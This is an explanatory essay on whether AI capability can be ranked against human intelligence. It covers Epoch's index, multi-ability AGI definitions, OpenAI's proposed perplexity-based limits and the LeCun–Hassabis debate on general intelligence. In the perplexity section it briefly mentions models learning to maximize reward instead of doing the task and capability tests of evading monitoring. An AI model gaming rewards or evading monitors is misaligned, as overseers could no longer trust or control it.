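The research group Epoch AI deals with this by stitching many benchmarks into a single scale, described in Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*. The method, item response theory, comes from educational testing, where it lets examiners compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model m gets a capability C, and each benchmark b gets a difficulty D and a slope α, which describes how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones:

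expected score = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

The function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 1, and a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score one half. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores. The explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* points out that not every model has to be tested on every benchmark. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared through other models that share benchmarks with them.

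On this index, Epoch AI gives o1-mini, a small reasoning model from 2024, a score of 136.6, with a 90 per cent interval from 133.0 to 138.0. OpenAI's o3 scores 147.1. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so GPT-5 has no interval. Only the differences between scores are meaningful, and the scale has no human reference point.

Epoch could try to add people to its index by giving them the benchmarks. But the equation assigns each benchmark a single difficulty, which works only if benchmarks that are hard for one test-taker are hard for all. This is mostly true among language models but far from true between machines and people. GPT-6 Astra solves nearly all of a set of research-level mathematics problems, while robots fail at most household tasks, which people find easier than the mathematics. A person's position on the index would therefore depend on which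 benchmarks Epoch happened to include, though the index would still rank models well.

A common factor also can't reflect abilities that nobody tests. Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, reviewed the benchmarks that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI published with three models from late 2025, and found very few that tested abilities such as adapting to changed circumstances, continuing to learn, or understanding other people. If models are weak at these, an index built from such benchmarks would hardly show it.

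### Kelly's attack on the ladder

The technology writer Kevin Kelly argues in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, a 2017 essay on The Technium, that intelligence has many dimensions and that "smarter than humans" is therefore a meaningless concept. He rejects the familiar picture of superintelligence that puts mice, chimpanzees, people and future machines on successive rungs of a ladder. Kelly names eight animals, including a parrot, an octopus and a gorilla, and observes that no measurement can rank them by intelligence. A squirrel can remember the locations of several thousand acorns, which no person could do, and a calculator is better than anyone at arithmetic.

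Kelly is right that intelligence has many dimensions, but that alone doesn't establish the conclusion. If one mind is at least as good as another on every dimension and better on some, it dominates the other and is smarter however we combine the dimensions. To rule this out for machines, Kelly adds that engineering always involves trade-offs, so one mind that does everything can't do each thing as well as a specialist. Machines as a class run faster, lift more and cut more precisely than people, but no single machine beats an average person at everything that person does.

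The argument about trade-offs fails because an AI can lose to specialized programs and still be smarter than people. A general-purpose AI will probably always lose to a dedicated chess program at chess, but people lose to that program too. Trade-offs also limit what a designer can do with a fixed amount of resources, and AI developers keep adding more. A modern phone is a better camera than most cameras of the 1990s, and a better calculator too. Kelly's point might still hold for some pairs of abilities, but scores on the AI benchmarks that Krakauer analysed rose together for years.

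### An example with six abilities

The following invented scores show what can be said without a single scale. Each ability is scored so that a competent professional gets 100.

| Ability | Person | Early system | Later system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 100 | 180 | 300 |
| Mathematics | 100 | 160 | 280 |
| Writing | 100 | 120 | 200 |
| Planning | 100 | 80 | 150 |
| Vision | 100 | 70 | 130 |
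| Learning on the job | 100 | 50 | 100 |

We can't rank the early system against the person without weighting the abilities, since each is ahead on three. With equal weights, the system averages 110 and scores higher than the person. If planning, vision and learning on the job count double, the system averages about 96 and scores lower. Whenever each profile leads on at least one ability, the ranking depends on the weights, because we can put nearly all the weight on an ability where either one leads. A general formula such as universal intelligence, which fixes the weights mathematically, settles the ranking only for those who accept its weights.

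The later system dominates the person, so no choice of weights can put the person ahead. This is true whatever the units, because it depends only on who is ahead on each ability. A score of 300 for knowledge needn't mean three times as much knowledge.

The machine is never simply as intelligent as the person. Until its weakest ability reaches 100, it still can't do something the person can, and by then it is far ahead on almost everything else. A capability profile like this is called jagged. A commenter on the forum post *Taboo "human-level intelligence"* made the same point about real systems, suggesting that AI might reach superintelligence while always being clearly worse than people at some things and better at others. For such a system, "human level" would be a period of years, beginning when it first passes people at something important and ending when it is no longer worse than them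 at anything.

### A definition with ten abilities

In October 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a definition of AGI that keeps a profile of separate abilities. Krakauer summarises it as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The abilities come from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, psychologists' main classification of human abilities, which has g at the top, broad abilities below it and narrow ones at the bottom. The definition uses ten broad abilities: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed.

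Each ability contributes at most 10 points out of 100, so excelling at mathematics can't make up for a poor memory. At publication, GPT-4 scored 27 and GPT-5 a little under 60, and both got zero for storing long-term memories. These scores are now mainly of historical interest, because several generations of models have followed GPT-5.

Capping each ability's score at 100 solves one of the problems in the six-ability example. The early system's scores then average 83 and the later system's average 100, so a full score means that a system is at least as good as the person at everything. But the capped score doesn't measure how far above people a system is. A machine that had just caught up on its last weakness would get the same score as one far ahead on all ten abilities.

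Any score below the maximum still depends on how the abilities are weighted. A system that was perfect except for being unable to store new memories would score 90, although it would forget each day's work by the next morning and might be useless in most jobs. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge this. The list of abilities also comes from psychologists, who developed it by studying how people differ from one another, so it could easily leave out abilities that every healthy adult has and a machine lacks.

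Mineault and colleagues think that many of AI's present weaknesses are of this sort, because they come from mental processes that leave few traces in written text. In one test, they asked leading models of late 2025 for a web page for practising three simple chess endgames. The models wrote competent code for a board with movable pieces but most often filled it with impossible positions. A novice programmer might struggle with the board but would check that the endgames worked. The researchers expect that later models may not make this mistake, and offer it as an example of how hard it is to predict what a model will get wrong.

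Even within one ability, whether a model or a person ranks higher can depend on the difficulty of the task. One common measure of AI progress is the length of software task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. Between GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos, this length rose from 4 minutes to 16 hours. Mineault and colleagues compared it with the length at which models succeed 80 per cent of the time. For models since GPT-4, the 80 per cent length is about a fifth of the 50 per cent length, while for people it is a twenty-fifth.

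Suppose a person and a model both complete half of all 16-hour tasks, so they look equal by that measure. The model would complete 80 per cent of tasks that take about three hours, while the person would manage that rate only on tasks of about 40 minutes. If their success rates keep following the same curves, the person would do better on tasks much longer than 16 hours. The model's success rate falls faster as tasks get longer, perhaps because people are better at noticing that something has gone wrong and changing course.

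### A limit on how far AI may exceed people

The question of a single scale became practical on 30 November 2026, when Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for limits on superintelligence that would be defined relative to human ability and adjustable over time. According to Portfolio's *Állami szabályozást és közös védőkorlátokat sürgetnek a vezető AI-cégek az emberi kontroll* (2026), developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before crossing each limit. Infobae's *Otra vez la burra al trigo* (2026) objects that the proposal suggests a yardstick but gives no number, deadline or arbiter.

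The suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, makes the case for it in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each point they assign a probability to every possible next token. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities a model gave to the N tokens that actually came next, then

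loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2 and a loss of 0.69. Pachocki reports the loss, also called log-perplexity, and lower is better.

GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the model that began to produce OpenAI's groundbreaking results in mathematics about 0.76. From GPT-3.5 to the mathematics model, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from about 37 per cent to 47 per cent. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, which corresponds to a probability of about 50 per cent, but doesn't know what they will be. Loss is attractive as a measure because it has stayed useful from one generation to the next, while the benchmarks of the GPT-3 period were largely saturated by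 the time of GPT-4.

Perplexity, though, is a seriously flawed measure of how far AI exceeds people. In 2022 Buck Shlegeris and colleagues had people predict the next token in ordinary web text, and the people did worse than even one of the smallest versions of GPT-3. By this measure, machines passed human level before ChatGPT existed, even though those same people could easily outdo that model at arithmetic, planning or writing a sensible letter.

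This is probably because next-token prediction rewards a lot of knowledge that people have no use for, such as exactly how often one phrase follows another. OpenAI's published loss figures are even further from ordinary human ability, because the company measured them on its own internal code. If we tested programmers on the same code and marked their loss on the chart, we would learn how well people predict tokens, but not the loss at which a model becomes as good as a person at mathematics or at running a company.

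Perplexity could still be useful for ranking models against one another, as g is for people. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, took up that question in a reply on 4 December, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomes OpenAI's openness and publishes Anthropic's own loss curve, but points out that loss covers only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model practises tasks such as solving problems and writing code and is rewarded for good results, which can make it far more capable without lowering the loss. Kaplan compared loss with Anthropic's version of Epoch's index, and IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议* gives the figures for four OpenAI models.

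| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss but differ by 22 points on the index, more than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but is well behind o3. A limit based on loss alone would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Zvi Mowshowitz finds the same pattern over a longer period in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, where the loss hardly changes between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart.

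Pachocki concedes that reasoning at length makes models much more capable without lowering their perplexity, and that scores from different companies are hard to compare because the companies train and test on different text. Mowshowitz adds that companies divide text into tokens differently, which changes the score. Microsoft could report a comparable figure, 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base, only because it used the same tokens as OpenAI and had access to OpenAI's test text.

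Loss has another weakness as a measure of the room above human level. No reader can fully predict what comes next in a text, so the loss can't reach zero, and nobody knows how low it can go. Pachocki expects that near this floor, small improvements in loss will correspond to large gains in intelligence. If so, equal drops in loss won't mean equal gains in ability, and a fall from 0.76 to 0.70 may matter more than a fall from 0.99 to 0.93.

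The proposal could still help slow AI down. Companies could agree not to go below a loss of 0.70 until they have better ways to monitor their models, and the agreement would work without anyone knowing where people belong on the scale. Kaplan worries that developers would game the measure or rely more on reinforcement learning, in which badly designed rewards can teach a model to maximize its score instead of doing the task. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) notes that Kaplan also said companies held at a limit could spend the time finding better training methods.

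Kaplan would rather combine several measures, including benchmarks run after all training is finished, records of how much AI is speeding up research, audits by outsiders working inside the companies, and direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring. The monitoring tests measure one ability against the people and software meant to keep the model in check, so the comparison with people has a definite meaning even though the model may be far better than them at mathematics and worse at kitchen tasks.

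## Whether human intelligence is general or specialised

Every list of abilities used to compare people with machines contains only tasks that somebody thought of. If people can do only a small share of all possible tasks and never notice the rest, any such list will make human abilities look more general than they are. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has argued this for years. In December 2025 he said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He said that people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialised and its generality is an illusion.

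Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree in the kinds of problem it learns from. But he called brains "extremely general", because in principle they can learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* quotes both men at length.

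The two also disagreed about chess. LeCun said people are terrible at it because they can't hold enough positions in memory to search the tree of possible moves. Hassabis thought it more remarkable that people had invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

LeCun was talking about how well people play chess, while Hassabis was talking about how many kinds of things they can learn to do. In an interview, *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun says that if our intelligence were general, a $30 gadget couldn't beat us at chess. That follows only if "general" means being the best at everything, and nobody in this dispute thinks people are general in that sense. LeCun has a better argument, about range, in which he tries to count the tasks that are beyond us.

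### Counting the tasks a brain can't do

LeCun gave this argument in an earlier interview, the AI Podcast's *Yann LeCun*. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. Suppose each fibre is either active or silent, so that the eye sends a string of a million ones and zeros. To recognise a face, for example, the brain has to answer yes or no to each string it might receive. A rule that gives a yes-or-no answer for every possible string is called a Boolean function, and each one is a possible visual task.

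The number of possible functions grows very quickly with the number of fibres. Two fibres can carry 4 patterns, and a function assigns yes or no to each pattern, so there are 2^4, or 16, functions. Five fibres can carry 32 patterns, which allows about 4.3 billion functions. With ten fibres, the number of functions has 309 digits. A million fibres can carry 2^1,000,000 patterns, which allows 2^(2^1,000,000) functions. In the interview, LeCun gives 2^1,000,000 as the number of functions, but that is the number of patterns, so he understates his case.

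LeCun then says that the visual cortex can compute only a tiny sliver of these functions. He doesn't say how tiny, but we can estimate a rough limit. If a brain can store 10^15 bits, it has at most 2^(10^15) states and can't represent more functions than that. Specifying an arbitrary function from the full set would take 2^1,000,000 bits, a number with about 301,000 digits. He concludes that we are "ridiculously specialized".

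The arithmetic is right, but the same conclusion would hold for every physical object. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms, and a computer that stored a bit on each of them would still cover practically none of the functions. Almost all of the functions assign yes and no to strings without any pattern. The only way to describe such a function is to list its answer for every string, and practice on some strings doesn't help with the next, so it is unreasonable to fault people for failing at these tasks.

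Counting also can't identify a patterned task that people are unable to learn. Computer programs of up to a megabyte, or 8 million bits, can compute fewer than 2^8,000,001 different functions. That is far fewer than the 2^(10^15) states of the imagined brain, so counting doesn't rule out a person learning any one of them. To show that people are specialised in a way that machines needn't be, LeCun needs examples of patterned tasks that a machine can learn and people can't.

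In one of his thought experiments, LeCun imagines cutting a baby's optic nerve and inserting a device that connects the fibres to the brain in a scrambled but fixed order. The brain would still receive all the information, but LeCun is sure that the child would never see as well as other people, because the visual cortex mainly connects neurons that receive signals from neighbouring points in the scene. This is plausible but untested. A computer could probably undo the scrambling, since fibres from neighbouring points tend to be active together, and these correlations would reveal the original layout.

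LeCun also said, in a talk reported by Columbia Engineering, that there are whole classes of problem we can't conceive of. His example is a container of gas. We describe it by its pressure, volume and temperature, and call the rest, the motion of every molecule, heat. That motion might have a strong structure that we aren't wired to perceive.

People have often discovered things they weren't wired to perceive, such as radio waves. They have also noticed in themselves the weaknesses that LeCun usually lists, including chess, route planning and solving equations. Some blind spots may still be impossible for us to describe, but nobody can give an example of one, so we can't estimate how many there are or how much they matter.

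### No free lunch

LeCun also appeals to the "no free lunch" theorems, which David Wolpert proved for machine learning in the 1990s. LeCun takes them to mean that any system can learn only a small number of tasks efficiently, so a completely general intelligence is impossible. In the best-known version, a learner sees the right answers for some cases and has to predict the answers for others. If every possible set of yes-or-no answers is equally likely, every learner gets half of the unseen cases right on average.

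For example, suppose a forager finds four kinds of mushroom: small red, large red, small brown and large brown. Each kind is either safe or poisonous, so there are 16 possibilities. The forager learns that both red kinds are poisonous and the small brown kind is safe, and has to guess whether the large brown kind is safe. Only two of the 16 possibilities fit what the forager has learned, one in which the large brown kind is safe and one in which it is poisonous. If these are equally likely, either guess has an even chance of being right, although most people would guess that it is safe because colour seems to be what matters.

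One forager might always guess according to the simplest pattern, while another always guesses the opposite. The pattern is simple in six of the 16 possibilities. In those six, the mushrooms are all poisonous or all safe, or colour alone or size alone decides which are poisonous.

| Forager | Right in the 6 simple worlds | Right in the other 10 | Right in all 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers simple patterns | 6 | 2 | 8 |
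| Guesses the opposite | 0 | 8 | 8 |

The foragers tie over all 16 worlds, as the theorem requires. If the real world is one of the six simple ones, the first forager is always right and the contrary one is always wrong. The theorem shows that every learner needs assumptions, because whatever it gains in some worlds it loses in others, but it doesn't show that those other worlds ever occur.

Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* gives the exact condition for a related theorem about searching for the best option. All search methods perform equally well on average if the possible problems are equally likely and shuffling the values within any one of them always produces another problem in the set. The 16 mushroom worlds meet this condition, but the six simple ones don't. For example, shuffling the world where only red mushrooms are poisonous can produce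 one where the small red and large brown kinds are poisonous, which isn't among the six. Igel and Toussaint conclude that the sets of problems people face in practice are unlikely to meet the condition.

There is also direct evidence that real problems are far from a random draw. Simplicity can be measured by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given string of data. A trillion zeros have low complexity because a short program can print them. The chance that a random string can be compressed by 30 bits or more is below one in 500 million. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) showed in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that the labels in many real data sets can be compressed heavily. They also rearranged tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays and clicks, into images and gave them to neural networks designed for photographs.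 The networks still learned to generalise, even though the tables had no spatial structure.

A defender of LeCun could fairly answer that people chose those data sets, so they contain patterns that people care about. But neither the networks nor brains were designed for airline delays. If very different subjects share enough structure for one learner to handle them all, that learner can be general in a useful sense without being able to learn everything. The theorem doesn't favour specialists either, because their performance averaged over every possible world is no better than any other learner's.

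### Universal intelligence

Hassabis contrasted general intelligence with universal intelligence, which has an exact definition. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, started from the idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then turned it into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all μ in E

Here π is the agent, such as a person, an animal or a program. An environment μ is anything the agent can act on that sends back observations and rewards, such as a game, a maze or a job. E is the set of all environments whose behaviour a computer program could describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, in bits. The agent's universal intelligence, Υ, is the weighted sum of its expected rewards across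 all environments in E, with simpler environments given more weight.

Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has about one in a million. Legg and Hutter point out that Deep Blue would get a very low score, since it does well in only one fairly complicated environment. A crude program that remembers which actions have led to reward would score higher. The no-free-lunch theorem doesn't apply, because the environments aren't equally likely.

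Nobody can calculate a universal intelligence score. To find the shortest program that describes an environment, we would have to rule out every shorter program, including those still running, and Turing proved in 1936 that there is no general method for determining whether a program will ever finish. The score is also a sum of infinitely many terms. Legg and Hutter suggest replacing K, the length of the shortest program, with a computable measure that also counts running time, and testing agents on a large sample of environments.

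The weights are also open to dispute. They are based on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence. Legg and Hutter observe that intelligence tests already rely on it. Nearly everyone continues the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the four numbers equally well and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor as a basis for defining intelligence.

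Someone who accepts the principle still has to choose a programming language for measuring simplicity. Switching languages changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, which Legg and Hutter consider small for any reasonable choice. But a change of 20 bits could alter an environment's weight by a factor of about a million. That could reverse the ranking of two agents with different strengths, as changing the weights on the list of six abilities could.

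Universal intelligence still helps clarify what Hassabis meant. People would surely score well below the maximum, which is achieved by AIXI, an idealised agent that no computer could run. An unaided person would fail in many environments that are trivial for a machine, such as one that rewards repeating the symbol shown 500 steps earlier. If LeCun means that people lack universal intelligence, he is right, and Hassabis never denied it.

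### Learning anything, given enough time

Hassabis argues that human intelligence is general because brains, like today's large AI models, are approximate Turing machines. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can run any program. His argument has some support, since a person with a pencil and enough paper can follow any program's instructions one step at a time. This ability is also part of the case for calling people "universal explainers", who could in principle understand anything that can be understood.

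At one step per second without sleep, a person would need about 32 years to carry out the billion steps that an ordinary computer can do in about a second. An hour of the computer's work would take the person more than 100,000 years, so for almost any practical purpose they couldn't do it.

Being able to run any program is also a very low bar. A home computer from 1982 is an approximate Turing machine too, and nobody calls it generally intelligent. It can run whatever program we give it, but to learn, it would have to find the program itself. A machine can do that in principle by trying every program, but even for programs 100 bits long, it would have about 10^30 to try. People are impressive because they find good solutions after a few attempts, and that ability doesn't follow from being a Turing machine.

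In February 2026 LeCun and three colleagues made a similar reply in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, a paper led by Judah Goldfeder (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They argue that even if brains are roughly equivalent to Turing machines, which they don't think is obvious, limited memory, time and attention confine people to a tiny fraction of possible problems. They are right about the limits, but they measure that fraction against all possible functions, so the objection to LeCun's counting argument applies here too.

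Hassabis's point about chess and the 747 doesn't depend on unlimited time. Humans didn't evolve to design aircraft, but they learned to do it within a few generations. This is good evidence that human learning extends far beyond the problems that shaped it. Finding out how far requires evidence, because the answer doesn't follow from the definition of a Turing machine.

### Efficiency and scope

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, had already taken a position between the two. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines a system's intelligence as its efficiency at acquiring skills over some range of tasks. Any measure of that efficiency must allow for what the system knew at the start, how much it practised, and how much the tests differed from that practice.

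If two people study Portuguese for 100 hours and one ends up speaking it much better, that person is more intelligent over this small range of tasks by Chollet's definition, unless they already spoke Spanish. Skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can increase a program's skill by building in knowledge or adding practice. OpenAI's program Five beat top players at the video game Dota 2 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of practice. Within days of its public release, players who weren't champions had found ways to beat it reliably.

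Legg and Hutter deliberately left computing resources out of their definition. If a rat could reason as well as a person, they argue, we wouldn't call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller. But their measure rewards learning quickly from experience, so they disagree with Chollet less than it seems. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all we ordinarily mean by the word.

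That doubt seems justified for current AI. A language model trained on much of the internet may be a very inefficient learner and still prove theorems that no mathematician could. Chollet's definition is useful for predicting how a system will handle new kinds of tasks, but to know what it can do today, we have to measure its skill.

Chollet compares the generality of the human mind to that of the human body. People who are good at one sport tend to be good at others, so we can speak of general fitness. Human bodies evolved for life on the African savanna but can also climb Everest and swim the Channel. However, they are useless on the surface of Venus and in most of the rest of the universe. Chollet thinks the mind's abilities likewise extend well beyond what they evolved for but don't suit most conceivable tasks.

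The comparison with the universe has the same weakness as LeCun's counting argument, since most conceivable tasks are patternless. Chollet has better evidence in the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a set of points. When there are only a few points on a flat map, people quickly find nearly the best route by eye. When asked for the longest route instead, they do worse than the very simple rule of always going to the farthest remaining point. The two tasks have almost identical descriptions, so universal intelligence would give them similar weights. People seem to be good at the first because it resembles finding their way around, which their ancestors had to do.

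LeCun's argument lacked an example like this one, in which the task has a clear pattern, a trivial program does it better than people, and the best explanation is that human minds evolved for something else. Similarly, people pack shapes well in two dimensions, less well in three and hardly at all in four. Chollet notes that groups and tools can extend what people do, but he regards this gain as gradual and short of universality.

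For Chollet, generality is therefore a matter of degree and makes sense only relative to a chosen range of tasks. He sees no reason to assume that human learning efficiency is the highest possible, and he expects that machines could also cover a wider range of tasks. If so, a machine could surpass people by learning the same things from less experience or by learning things that people can't.

### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

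Goldfeder and colleagues go further than Chollet and want to drop the word "general" altogether. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever. He is clearly weak compared with the best computers, and writing a program that beats him is no longer particularly hard. They argue that we consider him good only because other people are so much worse.

This shows that "good at chess" depends on a comparison, but not that the comparison with computers is the objective one. By that standard, Deep Blue was good at chess in 1997 and is bad at it now, although its play hasn't changed. Perfect play would be an objective standard, but we don't know how close even today's best programs come to it. Like LeCun's $30 gadget, Carlsen's defeats are evidence about the level people reach at chess, but not about how many other things people can learn.

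The paper sets three tests for any definition of the field's goal. The goal must be feasible, at least in theory. The definition must be consistent, so that if it claims to be general, it really is. And progress must be assessable, with a clear way to measure it. Goldfeder and colleagues fail every well-known definition on at least one count:

- Universal intelligence is not feasible, because no finite system can do well in every computable environment.
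- Matching a well-educated adult, as Hendrycks and Bengio's group proposed, is not consistent, because people aren't general. Chollet's definition fails for the same reason.
- OpenAI's charter is not assessable, because testers would have to check an ever-growing list of tasks.

Two of these verdicts are too harsh. Universal intelligence is a scale, and a scale can be useful even if nothing reaches the top. The consistency test rests on the assumption that "general" must mean without limits, but the word is also used for things that have limits, such as a general store, which doesn't sell everything. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that words matter when they name the goal of a field, because people who think humans are general may set out merely to copy them. That worry is reasonable, but researchers can avoid that mistake without giving up the word "general".

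Some researchers propose replacing AGI with superhuman adaptable intelligence, or SAI. An SAI can adapt to exceed humans at any task they can do, and to perform useful tasks they can't. It is measured by how fast it acquires new skills. They expect specialised systems to reach SAI first, and write that the AI we use for protein folding shouldn't also be the one that does our laundry. Their main example is AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which did so well because its designers focused on a single problem.

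Specialised systems often do best at their own tasks, but recent history favours broad systems at least as much. Goldblum and colleagues describe how one type of neural network, the transformer, took over many tasks that used to need separate methods. GPT-6 Astra can work on research mathematics, play unfamiliar games and operate ordinary software. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that broad models often work by sending each query to a specialised part of the network. But the user still has one system that does many things, and a brain with specialised regions is also such a system.

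SAI doesn't clearly pass the paper's own tests either. An SAI has to exceed humans, so someone still has to choose a human baseline. Speed of learning can be measured on any one task, but checking whether a system can adapt to every human task requires the same endless list that counted against OpenAI's definition. The definition of SAI also sets no deadline, so a system that needed a century to learn plumbing would satisfy the wording, though it would score badly on speed.

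The paper is slightly inconsistent about which tasks count. Its abstract refers to anything "important" that people can do, while its formal definition covers any task people can do and applies a test of utility only to tasks they can't. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't defined utility. They mention economic value and agreement across society as candidates and leave the choice to others.

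"Anything important" is therefore no better defined than "human-level", and in one way it is worse, because importance depends on who is asked and when, whereas we can give some people a test and report how they did. LeCun mentions that mathematicians could once make a career of filling in tables of logarithms. Conversely, factoring large numbers had little practical use until the 1970s, when cryptographers began to rely on its difficulty.

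One phrase also can't replace the other, because a usable definition needs both. Importance determines which tasks count and how heavily (the μ in Majumdar's formula for generality), and human level sets how well a system has to do them.

Choosing tasks by importance has the advantage that it can include tasks no person can do. Nobody can work out the shape of a complicated protein in their head, so a human baseline would be close to zero and nearly any program would count as superhuman. AlphaFold's developers judged it by how closely its predictions matched structures measured in the laboratory. That comparison shows how much room is left for improvement, which a comparison with human performance could not show.

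## Slow neurons and small brains: the argument from hardware

One reason nobody can work out the shape of a protein in their head may be the head itself. The headroom argument generalises this idea. It starts from the physical limits of the brain and concludes that machines could go far beyond human ability. It has five premises:

1. Identifiable constraints, such as slow neurons and a small skull, limit human thought.
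2. These constraints come from biology and evolutionary history, not from the nature of intelligence.
3. Machines can escape them.
4. A mind that escapes them becomes more able.
5. The world rewards the added ability.

Muehlhauser made the argument in 2011 in *Plenty of Room Above Us*, which calls the human level "a minor pit stop" on the way to the highest intelligence that physics allows. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a longer list of machine advantages in *Superintelligence* (2014), and AI Impacts reprints the passage in *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI quantify the speed advantage in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). None of them lays out the premises this way, but the conclusion depends on all five. For example, fast hardware doesn't matter if speed adds no ability, and added ability matters little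 if there is little to use it on.

### Brains and chips compared

Most of the figures below are Bostrom's. The power figures come from *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, a blog post that criticises the usual conclusion from such comparisons.

| | Human brain | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Switching rate | up to about 200 times a second | about 2 billion times a second |
| Signal speed | up to 120 metres a second | up to 300 million metres a second |
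| Size | just under 100 billion neurons, inside a skull | a warehouse or larger |
| Power | about 20 watts | about 700 watts for one Nvidia H100 chip |

A modern processor therefore runs about 10 million times as fast as a neuron fires, and light carries signals about 2.5 million times as fast as axons, the fibres that connect neurons. Muehlhauser assumes slower axons, at 75 metres a second, and gets a ratio of about four million, but the difference hardly matters when the gap is this large.

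Slow neurons limit how many steps the brain can perform one after another in a given time. Bostrom estimates that anything the brain does in under a second uses at most about a hundred sequential steps, and perhaps only a few dozen. Muehlhauser cites a 1982 paper by the computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard for the hundred-step limit. The brain compensates by performing an enormous number of operations at once. This works well for recognising a face, but not for long division, where each digit depends on the one before.

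Slow signals also limit how large a brain can be while still working as a unit. If a signal travelling at 120 metres a second must cross the brain and return within a hundredth of a second, the brain can be at most 60 centimetres across. An electronic system under the same limit could be the size of a dwarf planet, but its signals would take as long to cross it and return as those in the 60-centimetre brain. Size and speed partly trade off in machines too, so a machine's advantages in each can't simply be multiplied together.

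The brain does better in only one row of the table, power. According to the blog post, a common estimate of the brain's computing power is about 10^15 operations a second, roughly the same as an H100 chip, which uses 35 times as much power. Such estimates are very rough, but the brain is clearly energy-efficient. Slow firing probably helps, because many slow parts can do the same work on less energy than a few fast ones.

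This supports the premise that the constraints come from biology. Slow neurons save energy, so they are a sensible design for an animal that has to find its own food. A machine connected to a power station can use energy less sparingly, though physics still sets a minimum energy requirement for some kinds of computation.

Some of the brain's constraints may be useful. Genewein and colleagues discuss an argument by the computer scientist Neil Lawrence, who points out that people can take in and pass on very little information compared with how much their brains process. To communicate and to predict one another, they have to reduce the world to abstractions. A machine that can exchange data very quickly has less need for abstractions and might never learn to form them.

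If Lawrence is right, removing a constraint could also remove an ability. Genewein and colleagues reply that models trained on human writing seem to pick up human abstractions, at least to some degree, but aren't sure that this is enough. Their reply seems reasonable for concepts that people already have, but it is less relevant to whether a machine would form new ones as good as theirs.

### The 10,000-fold estimate

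Yudkowsky and Soares start with transistors, the tiny switches in computer chips, which can switch at least a billion times a second. Even unusually fast neurons fire only about a hundred times a second. If one firing of a neuron, called a spike, takes a thousand transistor steps to reproduce, a machine could still go through a million spikes in a row each second:

1,000,000,000 / (1,000 × 100) = 10,000

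The machine would think 10,000 times as fast as a person. It would get through a year of human thought in about 53 minutes.

The thousand steps allow for how complicated a spike might be. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, the book's online supplement, considers a crude model in which each neuron is either on or off and fixed circuits determine which neurons fire next. That device could run at full transistor speed, but the supplement concedes that it probably wouldn't do what a brain does, because real spikes vary in strength and a brain made of fixed circuits couldn't learn. The supplement therefore assumes that hundreds of transistors represent each neuron and have to change state a thousand times, one after another, for every spike.

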